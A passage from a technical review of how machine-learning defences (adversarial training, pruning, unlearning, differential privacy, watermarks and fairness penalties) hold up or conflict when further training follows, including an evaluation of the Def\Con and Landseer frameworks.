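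Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the first network by alternating between l1 and l∞ attacks, more often using whichever kind currently caused more errors. This preserved much more of the old defence, with 54.3% accuracy against l∞ attacks instead of 33.9%, but made the new defence weaker, with 58.3% accuracy against l1 attacks instead of 70.2%.

In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the remaining loss comes from holding both defences, and the order of training seems to add nothing to it. Trained against l∞ alone, the network scored 48.1% on that attack. It scored 44.3% after fine-tuning on both kinds of attack, and 43.0% when Croce and Hein trained it on both from the start. By contrast, including the old attack in fine-tuning prevents most of the much larger loss that follows l1 training alone.

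### Several attacks in a row

Croce and Hein tested one later step at a time. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) considered a developer who must respond to new attacks as researchers publish them. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against l2 attacks for 100 passes, then fine-tuned it for ten passes each on StAdv, which bends the image slightly, then l∞, and then ReColor, which shifts the image's colours.

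The table below compares plain fine-tuning with a version that penalises sensitivity. The penalty grows with how far an attack can move the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. In each cell, the first figure is adversarial accuracy without the penalty and the second is adversarial accuracy with it.

| After training on | l2 | StAdv | l∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
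| l2 | 69.70% / 69.84% | 2.08% / 48.23% | 28.41% / 34.00% | 44.94% / 65.46% |
| StAdv | 45.45% / 62.22% | 54.50% / 61.50% | 6.09% / 21.40% | 41.98% / 70.87% |
| l∞ | 70.53% / 69.15% | 11.17% / 47.33% | 41.63% / 42.08% | 63.46% / 68.62% |
| ReColor | 66.47% / 61.58% | 3.93% / 25.77% | 29.60% / 27.43% | 69.03% / 69.26% |

Without the penalty, training on StAdv lowered l2 accuracy by 24 points. The next step, on l∞ attacks, raised it to slightly above its original level, although that step used no l2 attacks. StAdv accuracy instead fell from 54.5% to 3.93% over the two later steps. How much of a defence remains at the end of a sequence therefore depends on which attacks follow it, and a developer who measures it after only one step may overestimate or underestimate what will remain.

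The penalty comes from a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks:

loss under old attack − loss under new attack ≤ M · (average largest logit shift under the old attack + average largest logit shift under the new one) + D

M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If the new attack causes little loss and neither attack can move the logits far, the old attack can't cause much loss either. In the runs above, though, the fine-tuning penalty constrained the logit shift only under the new attack, so the theorem alone does not guarantee the better results on old attacks.

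The penalty reduced the first loss of l2 accuracy from 24 points to under eight. This comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because Dai and colleagues had also used it in the initial training. Before training on any StAdv attacks, the penalised network already withstood 48% of them, compared with 2% for the unpenalised network, so it had less to learn in the next step.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues started from networks trained without the penalty and added it only during fine-tuning. They tested 144 pairs of attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The share of images that the networks classified correctly under both attacks generally rose, by more than eight percentage points in the best case. These runs also continued to train on the old attack. When the researchers replaced the attack in the penalty with random noise, which takes much less computation,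 the results got worse for many pairs.

The l2 and l∞ robustness results come from the full AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the robustness that survived further training. But the results may understate how much a network would forget in practice, because each run is reported at the training pass that did best against all the attacks known so far. A client who doesn't know about the first defence would have no reason to choose that pass.

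### Pruning a robust network

Duddu and colleagues adversarially trained a network and then pruned it to remove a malicious backdoor (their combination C35). The damage from pruning shows how easily a second defence can destroy robustness, but it is not evidence of forgetting, because pruning is not fine-tuning.

| Measure | Clothing images (FMNIST) | Faces (UTKFace) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy, no defence | 7.96% | 0.00% |
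| Adversarial accuracy, adversarial training | 76.59% | 37.38% |
| Adversarial accuracy, then pruning | 46.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | 86.93% | 73.38% |
| Ordinary accuracy, then pruning | 90.39% | 80.28% |
| Attacker's backdoor success after pruning | 79.68% | 0.00% |

The relative regression rate is 0.45 on the clothing images and 1 on the faces. These losses are far too large to be noise. When Duddu and colleagues combined adversarial training with a tool that explains predictions without changing the weights, adversarial accuracy was 79.00% and 39.27%, within about two and a half points of the original figures.

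On the clothing images, the pruned network lost 30 points of robustness, and the backdoor still worked about four times out of five. On the face images, pruning completely removed both the backdoor and the robustness.

The rise in ordinary accuracy is harder to explain. Pruning a network without adversarial training lowered its ordinary accuracy, to 86.48% on clothing and 65.42% on faces. Pruning the adversarially trained network raised it to roughly the level of an undefended network, and on faces the two figures are identical. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the weights that memorise a backdoor overlap with those that learn from adversarial examples. That could explain the lost robustness, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy rose by seven points when pruning usually lowers it. Deleting the same number of weights at random would be a useful control, because it would show whether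 robustness is fragile in general or whether this method removes the specific weights that robustness depends on.

Duddu and colleagues tried four strengths of adversarial training and a range of pruning thresholds, and the conflict remained in every case.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny defines it, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records but still works on the rest. A company might do this after a customer asks it to delete their photographs. Most methods adjust the existing weights, so they can disturb robustness as any other later training can.

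In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) measured adversarial accuracy after unlearning on CIFAR-10. They compared networks from an ordinary stopping point with "grokked" networks, which had continued training long after they fitted the data, until their test accuracy suddenly improved. The two unlearning methods were gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the records to be forgotten, and ∇τ, which alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training on the remaining records.

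| Largest change to a pixel value | Gradient ascent, ordinary | Gradient ascent, grokked | ∇τ, ordinary | ∇τ, grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 20.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.10 | 12.5% | 19.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.15 | 11.7% | 18.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.20 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Liang and Li conclude that grokked networks keep their robustness advantage through unlearning. These networks do score higher on robustness than non-grokked ones afterwards, but the comparison includes no scores from before unlearning, so we can't tell how much robustness was lost. Neither kind of network had adversarial training, so unlearning had no deliberate defence to erase.

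The grokked networks' apparent advantage may also partly reflect an attack that works less well on them. Liang and Li refer to a multi-step attack but describe generating the images with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. After gradient ascent, the grokked networks lost only two points of accuracy when the permitted change was made four times as large. The largest permitted change was a fifth of the full brightness range, more than six times the usual limit for this dataset. A strong attack of that size would normally make an undefended network misclassify almost every image.

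*AMUN* (2025) tests unlearning on networks that already have a defence, adversarial training. For each record to be forgotten, the method finds a nearby adversarial example and fine-tunes the network on it, using the wrong label the network already gives it. After the method removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, an attack designed to detect training records did no better than guessing. This shows that a robust network can forget records, but not whether it stays robust afterwards.

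AMUN could weaken the defence because adversarial training teaches the correct label for attacked images, whereas AMUN teaches the wrong one for attacked versions of the forgotten records. However, more than 97% of these examples lay further from their training images in the robust networks than in ordinary networks, which may keep the damage away from the regions that adversarial training protects. Measuring adversarial accuracy before and after unlearning, separately for images near the forgotten records and for other test images, would show whether robustness falls.

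### Adding a watermark or a fairness penalty

None of these experiments involved adding a watermark to an already robust network or fine-tuning such a network with a fairness penalty. Adding a watermark during joint training lowered the adversarial accuracy of Szyller and Asokan's networks by up to 18 points, but adding one to an already robust network might lower it by a different amount.

A test would need a control for the fine-tuning itself. If an owner fine-tunes a robust network on clean photographs mixed with 100 secret images that serve as a watermark, and adversarial accuracy then collapses, the clean photographs could be the cause, as they were in Shafahi and colleagues' transfer runs. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same photographs without the secret images, would show how much of the loss the watermark caused. A test of a fairness penalty needs the same kind of control, with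 a copy fine-tuned without the penalty. It should also measure adversarial accuracy separately for each demographic group, because a stable average can hide a loss in one of them.

An owner who mainly wants to detect copies of a network made through its prediction service can avoid the problem by watermarking the service's answers instead of the network. Duddu and colleagues combined this kind of watermark with adversarial training and measured adversarial accuracy of 80.43% on the clothing images and 42.00% on the faces, no lower than with adversarial training alone.

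## Privacy guarantees, unlearning and fairness after further training

Epsilon describes a training procedure, so whether differential privacy survives a second fine-tuning step depends on which records that step uses, regardless of how far the weights move.

### The inequality and two rules that follow from it

In symbols, a training procedure T is differentially private if, for any two training sets X and X′ that differ in one record and every set R of possible models,

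Pr[T(X) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(X′) ∈ R] + δ

The small allowance, δ, covers rare outcomes that reveal more than ε permits. It has to be tiny because a procedure that publishes one of n records at random satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, an example from OpenDP's course slides, *lecture 7 composition*. For the 60,000 clothing images of FMNIST, δ should therefore be far below 1/60,000.

Suppose a later procedure f turns the finished model into a new one without reading X. For any set R of new models, let Q be the set of finished models that f turns into members of R. The new model is in R exactly when the finished model is in Q. The inequality holds for every set of finished models, including Q, so it also holds for R with the same ε and δ. If f makes random choices, the argument works for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average.

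If a network was trained with differential privacy, further fine-tuning that doesn't reuse the private data preserves the privacy guarantee. Researchers call this the post-processing property. It holds even if the fine-tuning runs for a million updates at any learning rate and destroys everything else the network had learned, so catastrophic forgetting can't remove the guarantee.

A different rule applies when the second step reads X. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who can see how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. The employer can't tell from one total who is being treated, but if the total rises by one on the day somebody joins, the employer can infer that the new employee is. Adding noise to each total hides the change, but every further total gives the employer more to compare.

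Under basic composition, releasing the results of two procedures with privacy budgets ε₁ and ε₂ has a combined budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The probability of a pair of results is the product of two probabilities. Changing one record multiplies the first by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Steinke proves this rule for independent runs. Fine-tuning starts from the first run's weights, so the two runs are not independent, but the same sum holds if the second run stays within its own budget for every possible set of starting weights. The δs also add up.

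### Three ways to continue from ε = 1.36

Take the clothing classifier that Duddu and colleagues trained with DP-SGD to ε = 1.36, and suppose its owner now trains it further.

If the owner uses only public images in the second step, ε stays at 1.36 for the private records. The developer must avoid using the private images both in computing gradients and in choices such as picking a learning rate or deciding when to stop. The same reasoning applies when the new data are private but come from other people. If the owner runs DP-SGD on those new records at ε = 1, ε is still 1.36 for the original records and is 1 for the new ones.

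If the owner instead runs DP-SGD at ε = 1 on the same records, basic composition gives a total ε of at most 2.36. Changing one record could then alter the probability of a result by a factor of about 10.6, up from 3.9.

The true figure is probably lower, because the worst case is unlikely. Steinke shows this for k numbers released with symmetric random noise. The most revealing results occur only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^−k. A developer who accepts a small δ can ignore such outcomes and claim a smaller total.

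The combined privacy budget is easy to calculate for Gaussian noise, the kind DP-SGD adds. The logarithm of the probability ratio then follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, and the ρs of successive releases add up. If each training run were a single Gaussian release, and we ignored outcomes with a probability of about three in ten million, budgets of 1.36 and 1 would combine to about 1.70, less than their sum of 2.36. But DP-SGD makes many noisy updates on random batches, so the owner would need accounting software to find the real total.

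In the third case, the owner fine-tunes on adversarial versions of the same private images, without clipping or noise. Each adversarial image is computed from a private one, so every update uses private data. The second step has no finite ε, so the sum gives no finite bound. The noise in the starting weights may still hide something about each record, but neither rule gives a way to measure how much. This would be like publishing exact totals after a series of noisy ones in Steinke's example.

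### When a later defence is free

Duddu and colleagues remark that any defence applied after differential privacy is "free" because of the post-processing property. This is true of the watermark they added to the answers of their privately trained models. They report the same ε before and after watermarking, 1.36 on the clothing images and 2.89 on the faces. This follows mathematically from the post-processing property, so no measurement of the watermarked service could have changed it.

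The remark does not hold in general. Their fine-tuning against malicious backdoors, for example, reuses a tenth of the original training set. If the owner applied it after DP-SGD, about 6,000 clothing images would lose their privacy guarantee. The other 54,000 would keep it because the second step never uses them, but the owner could no longer claim ε = 1.36 for the whole dataset.

A defence can also break the privacy guarantee without changing any weights. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect unrelated risks, describes tools that explain a prediction by returning the training records that influenced it. Running such a tool on a private model would disclose those records directly. The tool that Duddu and colleagues tested instead scores the parts of the input, which requires the model but not the training records.

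Fairness training raises the same problem, because the fairness penalty depends on private records and their group labels. One method in Duddu and colleagues' survey avoids the extra privacy loss by estimating fairness on a public dataset. The remark therefore holds for defences that use only the finished model and data from other sources, but not for most fine-tuning on the original data.

### What an attack can measure

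A membership-inference attack tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Its true-positive rate is the share of training records it identifies correctly, and its false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records. The OpenDP slides connect these rates to the guarantee:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this limit to the three cases, ignoring δ.

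| Second step | ε for the original records | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Training on public images | 1.36 | 3.9% |
| DP-SGD on the same records at ε = 1 | At most 2.36 | 10.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on the same records, without noise | No finite bound | 100% |

These upper limits apply to every attack, including those not yet invented. An experiment measures only how well one attack does, and the result can be low even when there is no guarantee. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) trained a network on celebrity photographs without differential privacy and deliberately overfitted it. It scored 94.2% on its training data and 76.8% on new images.

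They then used an attack that compares the network with others trained with and without a given record. The attack found 2.7% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. A weaker version, whose comparison networks never include the record, found 0.83%, no better than guessing. Both figures are below 3.9%, the maximum allowed by a guarantee of ε = 1.36. Waheed and colleagues also report that a well-trained network for the same photographs was not susceptible to the attack.

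Adversarial training can increase measured privacy leakage. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six robust training methods, and all six made networks more susceptible to membership inference than ordinary training did. They used the conventional kind of attack, which relies on the network's confidence in an unaltered input, and two new attacks that exploit the structure of robust defences. The leakage depended on how well robustness carried over to new images, the size of the perturbations in training, and the network's capacity.

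The dependence on new images may explain how adversarial training can reveal which images a network was trained on. If the network resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on unfamiliar ones, an outsider can attack an image and use the network's resistance as a clue to whether the image was in the training set. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan propose overfitting and memorisation as the causes of such side effects more generally.

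Song and colleagues compared robustly trained networks with undefended ones, so they did not measure the effect of adversarial fine-tuning on a network already trained with DP-SGD. But their results make it more likely that the third case would increase actual leakage as well as void the proof. If the owner used public images for the adversarial fine-tuning instead, the 3.9% ceiling would still apply to the original records, although the attack's success could rise within that limit.

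A finding about one privacy attack may not apply to another. Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a network's outputs. On census records, the attack's accuracy rose only slightly at the strongest training setting, from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex.

With face photographs, the attack's accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one setting but was 67.8% at a stronger one, with standard errors of roughly three to five points. Its accuracy for sex fell slightly. The face network was also not very robust, since it labelled only a third of attacked images correctly at the setting where the race attack did best. Waheed and colleagues could not tell whether adversarial training affects this risk.

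### Later training can hide old records

The forgetting that damages an owner's watermark can also protect the privacy of people whose records were in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied this effect with privacy attacks in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. By their definition (set out in the survey *Memorization in deep learning*, 2024), a training algorithm forgets a record to a level (A, α, k) if attack A's success rate is at most α once k steps have passed since the algorithm last used the record.

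For image classifiers, the researchers started two copies of a ResNet-50 from the same saved point in training on ImageNet. They added extra images to one copy's training, continued training both, and tried to tell their predictions apart. For language models, they inserted a single batch of 4,096 strings of random tokens, called canaries, with one to 100 duplicates of each distinct string. They then measured how well they could extract the canaries, and did a similar test on speech models. All three kinds of model forgot examples over time.

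This protection is weaker than a privacy budget. It holds for attack A, but a better attack might still find the record. It also applies only to the current weights, so anyone who kept an earlier copy can attack that instead. The count of k restarts whenever training reuses the record, such as when an owner fine-tunes on the original data. For a model trained with DP-SGD, later forgetting can lower the measured leakage but does not change ε.

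Forgetting may also protect some people later than others. *Memorization in deep learning* cites work by Maini and colleagues in which networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly during fine-tuning and atypical ones slowly. They measured which labels the networks gave, not whether a privacy attack succeeded. If privacy follows the same pattern, someone with an unusual but correctly labelled record would stay exposed longest. The randomly labelled images in a backdoor watermark resemble mislabelled examples, which could be one reason owners lose these watermarks so easily.

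### Unlearning that fine-tuning reverses

A company can use unlearning to remove the influence of certain records from a model instead of waiting for the model to forget them. Most unlearning methods have no mathematical guarantee, so test scores are the evidence that they worked, and a second fine-tuning step can change those scores. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, examined this in language models with a method they call K-FADE.

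The developer supplies a forget set, whose content the model should stop producing, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Each step changes the weights by

d = η · G⁻¹ · ∇L_F

L_F is a loss that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set, and η is the step size. G describes how sensitive the model's outputs on the retain set are to each direction in weight space. For a small step d, those outputs change by about ½dᵀGd, the same form as the curvature term that predicts accidental forgetting. Multiplying by G⁻¹ shrinks the update along sensitive directions, so the model forgets the forget set with less change to its outputs on the retain set.

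K-FADE lowered a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1% on questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, where guessing would give about 25%. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, lowered accuracy on the biology questions about as much.

In a separate test more closely related to privacy, McKinney and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about invented authors, made it unlearn a tenth of them, and compared it with a model retrained without those authors. A statistical test on the two models' preferences for correct answers could not distinguish them (p = 0.85). But an outsider could still infer from a model's answers whose data the developer had removed. When asked about one removed author's genre, a model that had unlearned 5% of the authors produced a string of garbled names, whereas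 the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer.

The researchers then tried to reverse the biology unlearning by fine-tuning for 200 steps on eight sequences at a time. They used three kinds of text: part of the forget set, harmless biology papers, and Wikipedia articles. Nearly all of the lost biology performance returned, and none of the methods they tested prevented this. Even the Wikipedia articles restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text better than the others did, but it did not resist training on related papers.

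Training on general articles for 200 steps is unlikely to have taught the models specialised biology. More plausibly, unlearning had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, as with the watermarks that Ngo and colleagues recovered by retraining. A developer could therefore accidentally reverse unlearning in a routine update.

McKinney and colleagues propose storing the unlearning update and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning:

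new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Adding the stored update lowered the biology scores again, even in models that had trained on the forget set itself, and K-FADE's update worked better than the other methods' updates. This takes little compute because the developer adds a stored list of numbers instead of repeating the unlearning. But it works only while the developer controls the weights, for example when customers fine-tune through an online service. Someone who has downloaded the model can leave the update out.

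The proposal is better suited to removing dangerous knowledge than to meeting a customer's deletion request, which McKinney and colleagues say their method does not cover. The stored update is computed from the forget set, so a company that kept it would hold something derived from the records it had promised to delete, and that might reveal information about them. The researchers also tested reversal and reapplication only on the biology material, so they did not show how easily the facts about the invented authors would return.

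If the original model was trained with DP-SGD, later training on Wikipedia cannot raise ε for the private records, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Unlearning after ordinary training has no such guarantee. Nothing limited the records' influence on the original weights, so later training may bring some of that influence back. Retraining from scratch without the records would avoid this problem, because the weights would contain no information from them for later training on unrelated data to restore.

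### Fairness after a second step

Duddu and colleagues used a fairness penalty to train a classifier that predicts from a face whether someone is under 30, and then added several other defences. Without the penalty, the classifier had an accuracy of 80.28% and an equalised-odds gap of 28.10 points between men and women.

| Added after fairness training | Changes the weights? | Gap, in points | Accuracy |
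|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 10.89 ± 2.84 | 76.85% |
| Watermark in the service's answers | No | 7.87 ± 4.72 | 76.95% |
| Fingerprint | No | 7.46 ± 5.43 | 78.67% |
| Explanations | No | 12.62 ± 4.20 | 80.52% |
| Pruning | Yes | 2.72 ± 3.20 | 66.73% |
| Pruning, then explanations | Yes | 8.12 ± 4.49 | 69.42% |

Pruning alone appears to have made the classifier fairer, with a relative regression rate of −0.47. However, the last two rows measure the same change to the weights, since the explanation tool does not alter the model, and their gaps differ by more than five points. The gap also ranged from 7.46 to 12.62 points in the four rows where the weights did not change. Variation of that size between runs could explain the 8.12 in the last row, but less easily the 2.72.

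Pruning lowered accuracy by about ten points, which also makes the smaller gap less valuable. A classifier that gave everyone the same label would have a gap of zero but would be useless. Part of the improvement may simply come from the network getting worse at telling younger people from older people of either sex.

Duddu and colleagues measured an even smaller gap when they applied the fairness penalty while training on data that already contained a watermark. The gap was 0.00 in all five runs, with accuracy of about 79%. This is joint training, so the result does not show whether fairness survives a later step. The figure is also surprising, because it would require exactly equal prediction rates for men and women in a network that mislabels a fifth of faces. One possible explanation, which the researchers do not discuss, is that they measured the gap on stamped images, nearly all of which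 receive the owner's label regardless of sex.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a fairness-trained classifier, because Duddu and colleagues left out pairs in which both defences act during training.

The gap may well widen in such tests. Fine-tuning for accuracy drops the penalty, so the network can recover the accuracy it lost to that penalty. Duddu and colleagues surveyed work in which adversarial training increased disparities when some groups had few examples. Other work in the survey traces the unfairness of DP-SGD to clipping, which changes the direction of the gradients.

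A useful experiment would fine-tune two copies of a fair classifier on the same data, one with the penalty and one without it, and report each group's error rates as well as the gap. It would need more than five runs of each. With a standard deviation of four or five points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could easily miss a rise of less than six points in the gap.

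## Predicting conflicts from stage and order

Eleven defences make 55 pairs, and testing one pair properly takes several training runs on each dataset. Duddu and colleagues designed Def\Con to let developers judge a pair without training anything. It needs four facts about each defence: the stage at which it acts, how much it changes, whether it relies on a weakness, and which weaknesses it suppresses.

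They designed it to improve on a simpler stage rule, under which two defences are compatible if they act at different stages and conflict if they act at the same one.

### The four questions

Def\Con takes the two defences in the order in which the developer applies them.

1. Do D1 and D2 act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does D2 change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, the pair conflicts. If not, it is compatible.
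3. Does D1 rely on a risk, meaning a weakness that attackers can also exploit, such as a backdoor? If so, go to question 4. If not, the pair is compatible.
4. Does D2 suppress that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, the pair conflicts. If not, it is compatible.

Duddu and colleagues call a change global if it modifies the whole network or transforms every training record, and local if it affects only particular records or answers. Pruning and adding a term to the training objective are global changes. Adding watermarked images to the data is a local change, and fingerprinting changes nothing.

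Suppose an owner watermarks a network by stamping a white patch on some of the training images, and a client later fine-tunes the network on clean images. The watermark acts on the data and the fine-tuning acts during training, so the stages differ. The watermark relies on a backdoor, which the fine-tuning suppresses, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. This matched the experiment, in which almost nothing of the clothing classifier's watermark survived.

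Suppose a developer adversarially trains a network and then trains it further with DP-SGD. Both defences act during training, and DP-SGD changes the whole network, so Def\Con again predicts a conflict. Duddu and colleagues attribute this conflict to catastrophic forgetting, in which a later global change at the same stage overrides the earlier defence.

Def\Con has a suppression rule for defences at different stages and a forgetting rule for defences at the same stage. The forgetting rule doesn't apply to the white-patch example, even though the client fine-tunes a finished network. Duddu and colleagues class the white-patch watermark as a pre-training defence because it starts in the data, although it is already in the weights when fine-tuning begins.

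### How the score breaks down

Duddu and colleagues compared the predictions with results for eight pairs of defences from earlier studies and 30 pairs that they tested themselves. They counted a new pair as conflicting if either defence performed worse in combination than alone on at least one dataset.

Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of two shares: the share of compatible pairs that the method labels correctly, and the share of conflicting pairs that it labels correctly. Of the 30 new pairs, Def\Con was right about all 22 compatible ones and five of the eight conflicts:

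½ · (22/22 + 5/8) = ½ · (100% + 62.5%) ≈ 81%

| Method | Pairs | Compatible pairs correct | Conflicts correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Def\Con | 8 known | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Stage rule | 8 known | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Def\Con | 30 new | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| Def\Con, after tuning | 30 new | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| Stage rule | 30 new | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

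The stage rule scored 36%, which is worse than the 50% from predicting that every pair is compatible. It missed all 11 conflicts because they were between defences at different stages, where it always predicts compatibility. The 50% is a fairer comparison for Def\Con's 81% than the stage rule's score.

The 90% is weaker evidence for Def\Con than the 81%, because Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con using the same literature that supplied the eight known pairs. The 81% comes from pairs they did not use to design it.

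However, all five conflicts that Def\Con predicted correctly among the new pairs combine a watermark that relies on a backdoor with a defence that removes backdoors. It missed the other three conflicts, so there is good evidence that it recognises this one problem but little evidence that it recognises others.

### The missed conflicts

One conflict that Def\Con misses is fairness training followed by a fingerprint (C17 in the paper's numbering). Def\Con predicts that the two are compatible because they act at different stages and a fairness penalty doesn't rely on a backdoor or any other risk. But on the face classifier, the fingerprint's p-value was 0.68, far above the 0.05 limit, so the owner could no longer prove ownership. The fairness gap stayed small.

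Duddu and colleagues suspect that fairness training moves the class boundaries that this fingerprint depends on. In an earlier survey, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan suggested that fairness training can make a network memorise some records from minority groups, which brings those records closer to a boundary. If enough of them move, the fingerprint may no longer tell training records from unfamiliar ones. Duddu and colleagues did not measure these distances. They tried four penalty strengths, four iteration counts and three numbers of fingerprints, but none of the combinations removed the conflict.

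Another wrong prediction concerns a dataset watermark followed by a watermark in the prediction service's answers (C32). On the face images, accuracy for the watermark in the answers fell from 78.10% to 62.26%. One of the 18 settings tried raised it to 70.19%, and the conflict was counted as resolved, which is why the overall score rose to 86%. The improvement is weak evidence that the conflict was resolved, because 70.19% is the best of 18 noisy results and has a standard deviation of almost five points.

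In both cases D1 damaged D2. None of Def\Con's questions cover this, since Questions 2 and 4 only concern damage that D2 does to D1. The same limitation affects a known pair that Def\Con labelled correctly, a backdoor watermark with adversarial training. Def\Con predicts damage to the watermark, but in Szyller and Asokan's experiments the network lost robustness instead. The survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan also cites work in which poisoned training data still harmed adversarially trained models, although those poisons lowered accuracy rather than planting backdoors.

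The third miss is adversarial training followed by pruning (C35). Pruning removed much or all of the network's robustness, as the forgetting rule would predict, but that rule doesn't apply here because pruning counts as a later stage.

Predicting a conflict whenever D2 changes the weights of a network that already has D1 would have given the right answer in this case. Seven of the 30 new pairs fit that description, and six of them conflicted. The exception was fairness training followed by pruning. Only two of the other 23 pairs conflicted, C17 and C32. This rule alone would have scored 85% on the new pairs, slightly more than Def\Con before tuning. The comparison favours the rule because it was chosen after the results were known, and five of the six conflicts it correctly predicts are again cases where a backdoor defence removed a watermark.

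### Ten pairs predicted to conflict and never tested

Five of the eleven defences act during training, and all five make global changes. The forgetting rule therefore predicts that every pair conflicts, in either order. Duddu and colleagues tested none of these ten pairs. They aimed to combine existing defences without modifying them, and they considered it non-standard to train for one defence and then the other.

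| Pair | Findings from related combinations in their survey |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fine-tuning against backdoors | Workable with an objective that covers both attacks |
| Adversarial training, watermark in the objective | None for this kind of watermark |
| Adversarial training, DP-SGD | Worse generalisation in one study, workable with modified objectives in others |
| Adversarial training, fairness penalty | Opposite effects on class boundaries, reduced by giving small groups more weight |
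| Fine-tuning against backdoors, watermark in the objective | None |
| Fine-tuning against backdoors, DP-SGD | DP-SGD itself reduces the effect of poisoned data |
| Fine-tuning against backdoors, fairness penalty | Outlier filters can remove too many minority records, but modified filters correct this |
| Watermark in the objective, DP-SGD | None for this kind of watermark |
| Watermark in the objective, fairness penalty | None |
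| DP-SGD, fairness penalty | Conflict, reduced by modified objectives |

The findings in the right-hand column don't come from training a network for one defence and then fine-tuning it for the other, so they can't confirm the forgetting rule.

The pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested do not confirm it either. Six of the new pairs share a stage, but in each, D2 makes a local change or none. For example, they pruned a network and then watermarked its answers, but did not try the reverse order.

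One of the eight known pairs may have tested the forgetting rule. It combines differential privacy with fairness, both applied before training, and an earlier study found them compatible. Def\Con also predicted compatibility, because Duddu and colleagues treated the changes as local. But their definition gives synthetic data made for privacy or fairness as an example of a global change. By that definition, the rule would have wrongly predicted a conflict, and the score on the known pairs would be 80% instead of 90%.

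The rule for same-stage pairs has two versions. In the flowchart, a pair conflicts whenever the second defence, D2, is global. In the appendix's formal version, a pair conflicts only if both defences are global. Suppose a company watermarks its service's answers and then prunes the network. The watermark is local and the pruning is global, so the flowchart predicts a conflict and the appendix predicts compatibility. The appendix seems more sensible, because the service can still alter its answers after pruning. The two versions agree on the ten untested pairs because all five defences involved are global.

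The prediction is hardest to accept when DP-SGD comes first, because it contradicts Duddu and colleagues' remark that any defence applied after differential privacy is "free". The outcome depends on whether the second step reuses the private records, but none of the four questions covers which data D2 uses.

### Running the combinations instead

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs combinations of defences instead of predicting the results. It packages each defence as a separate module, chains the modules in every valid order and scores the resulting models. To find the cause of a change, it compares each combination with a version that omits one defence, then looks for the smallest combination in which the change appears.

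Of the 35 defences the researchers surveyed, 11 had no public code, four worked only on tabular data, and six had bugs they could not fix. They built 11 of the remaining 14 into the framework and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. They treated a change of over 2% in any score as moderate and over 5% as severe.

The first results table in the Def\Con paper compares 15 pairs of defences with earlier work. Eight pairs conflict and seven are compatible. Answering the four Def\Con questions correctly predicts all seven compatible pairs but only two of the eight conflicts, a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Both correctly predicted conflicts involve a backdoor watermark. In three of the six missed conflicts, the second defence is a fingerprint or an explanation tool, which doesn't alter the model, so the second defence must have been the one damaged.

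Two of those three contradict Szyller and Asokan, who found that the dataset-inference fingerprint worked with both adversarial training and DP-SGD. Sharma and colleagues suggest that different versions of the defences and different metrics could explain the disagreement.

### What stage and order changed

Their second table covers new combinations of defences, several of which gave different results when one defence moved to another stage. Adversarial training conflicted with pruning after training, but when it was combined with filtering outliers from the data before training, both defences scored better. A backdoor watermark also conflicted with pruning but not with the filter. The fingerprint conflicted with adversarial training but not with a robustness tool applied after training.

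This comparison can help a developer choose between tools, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stage. The filter and the pruning method are different techniques with different metrics, so either the stage or the technique could account for the result.

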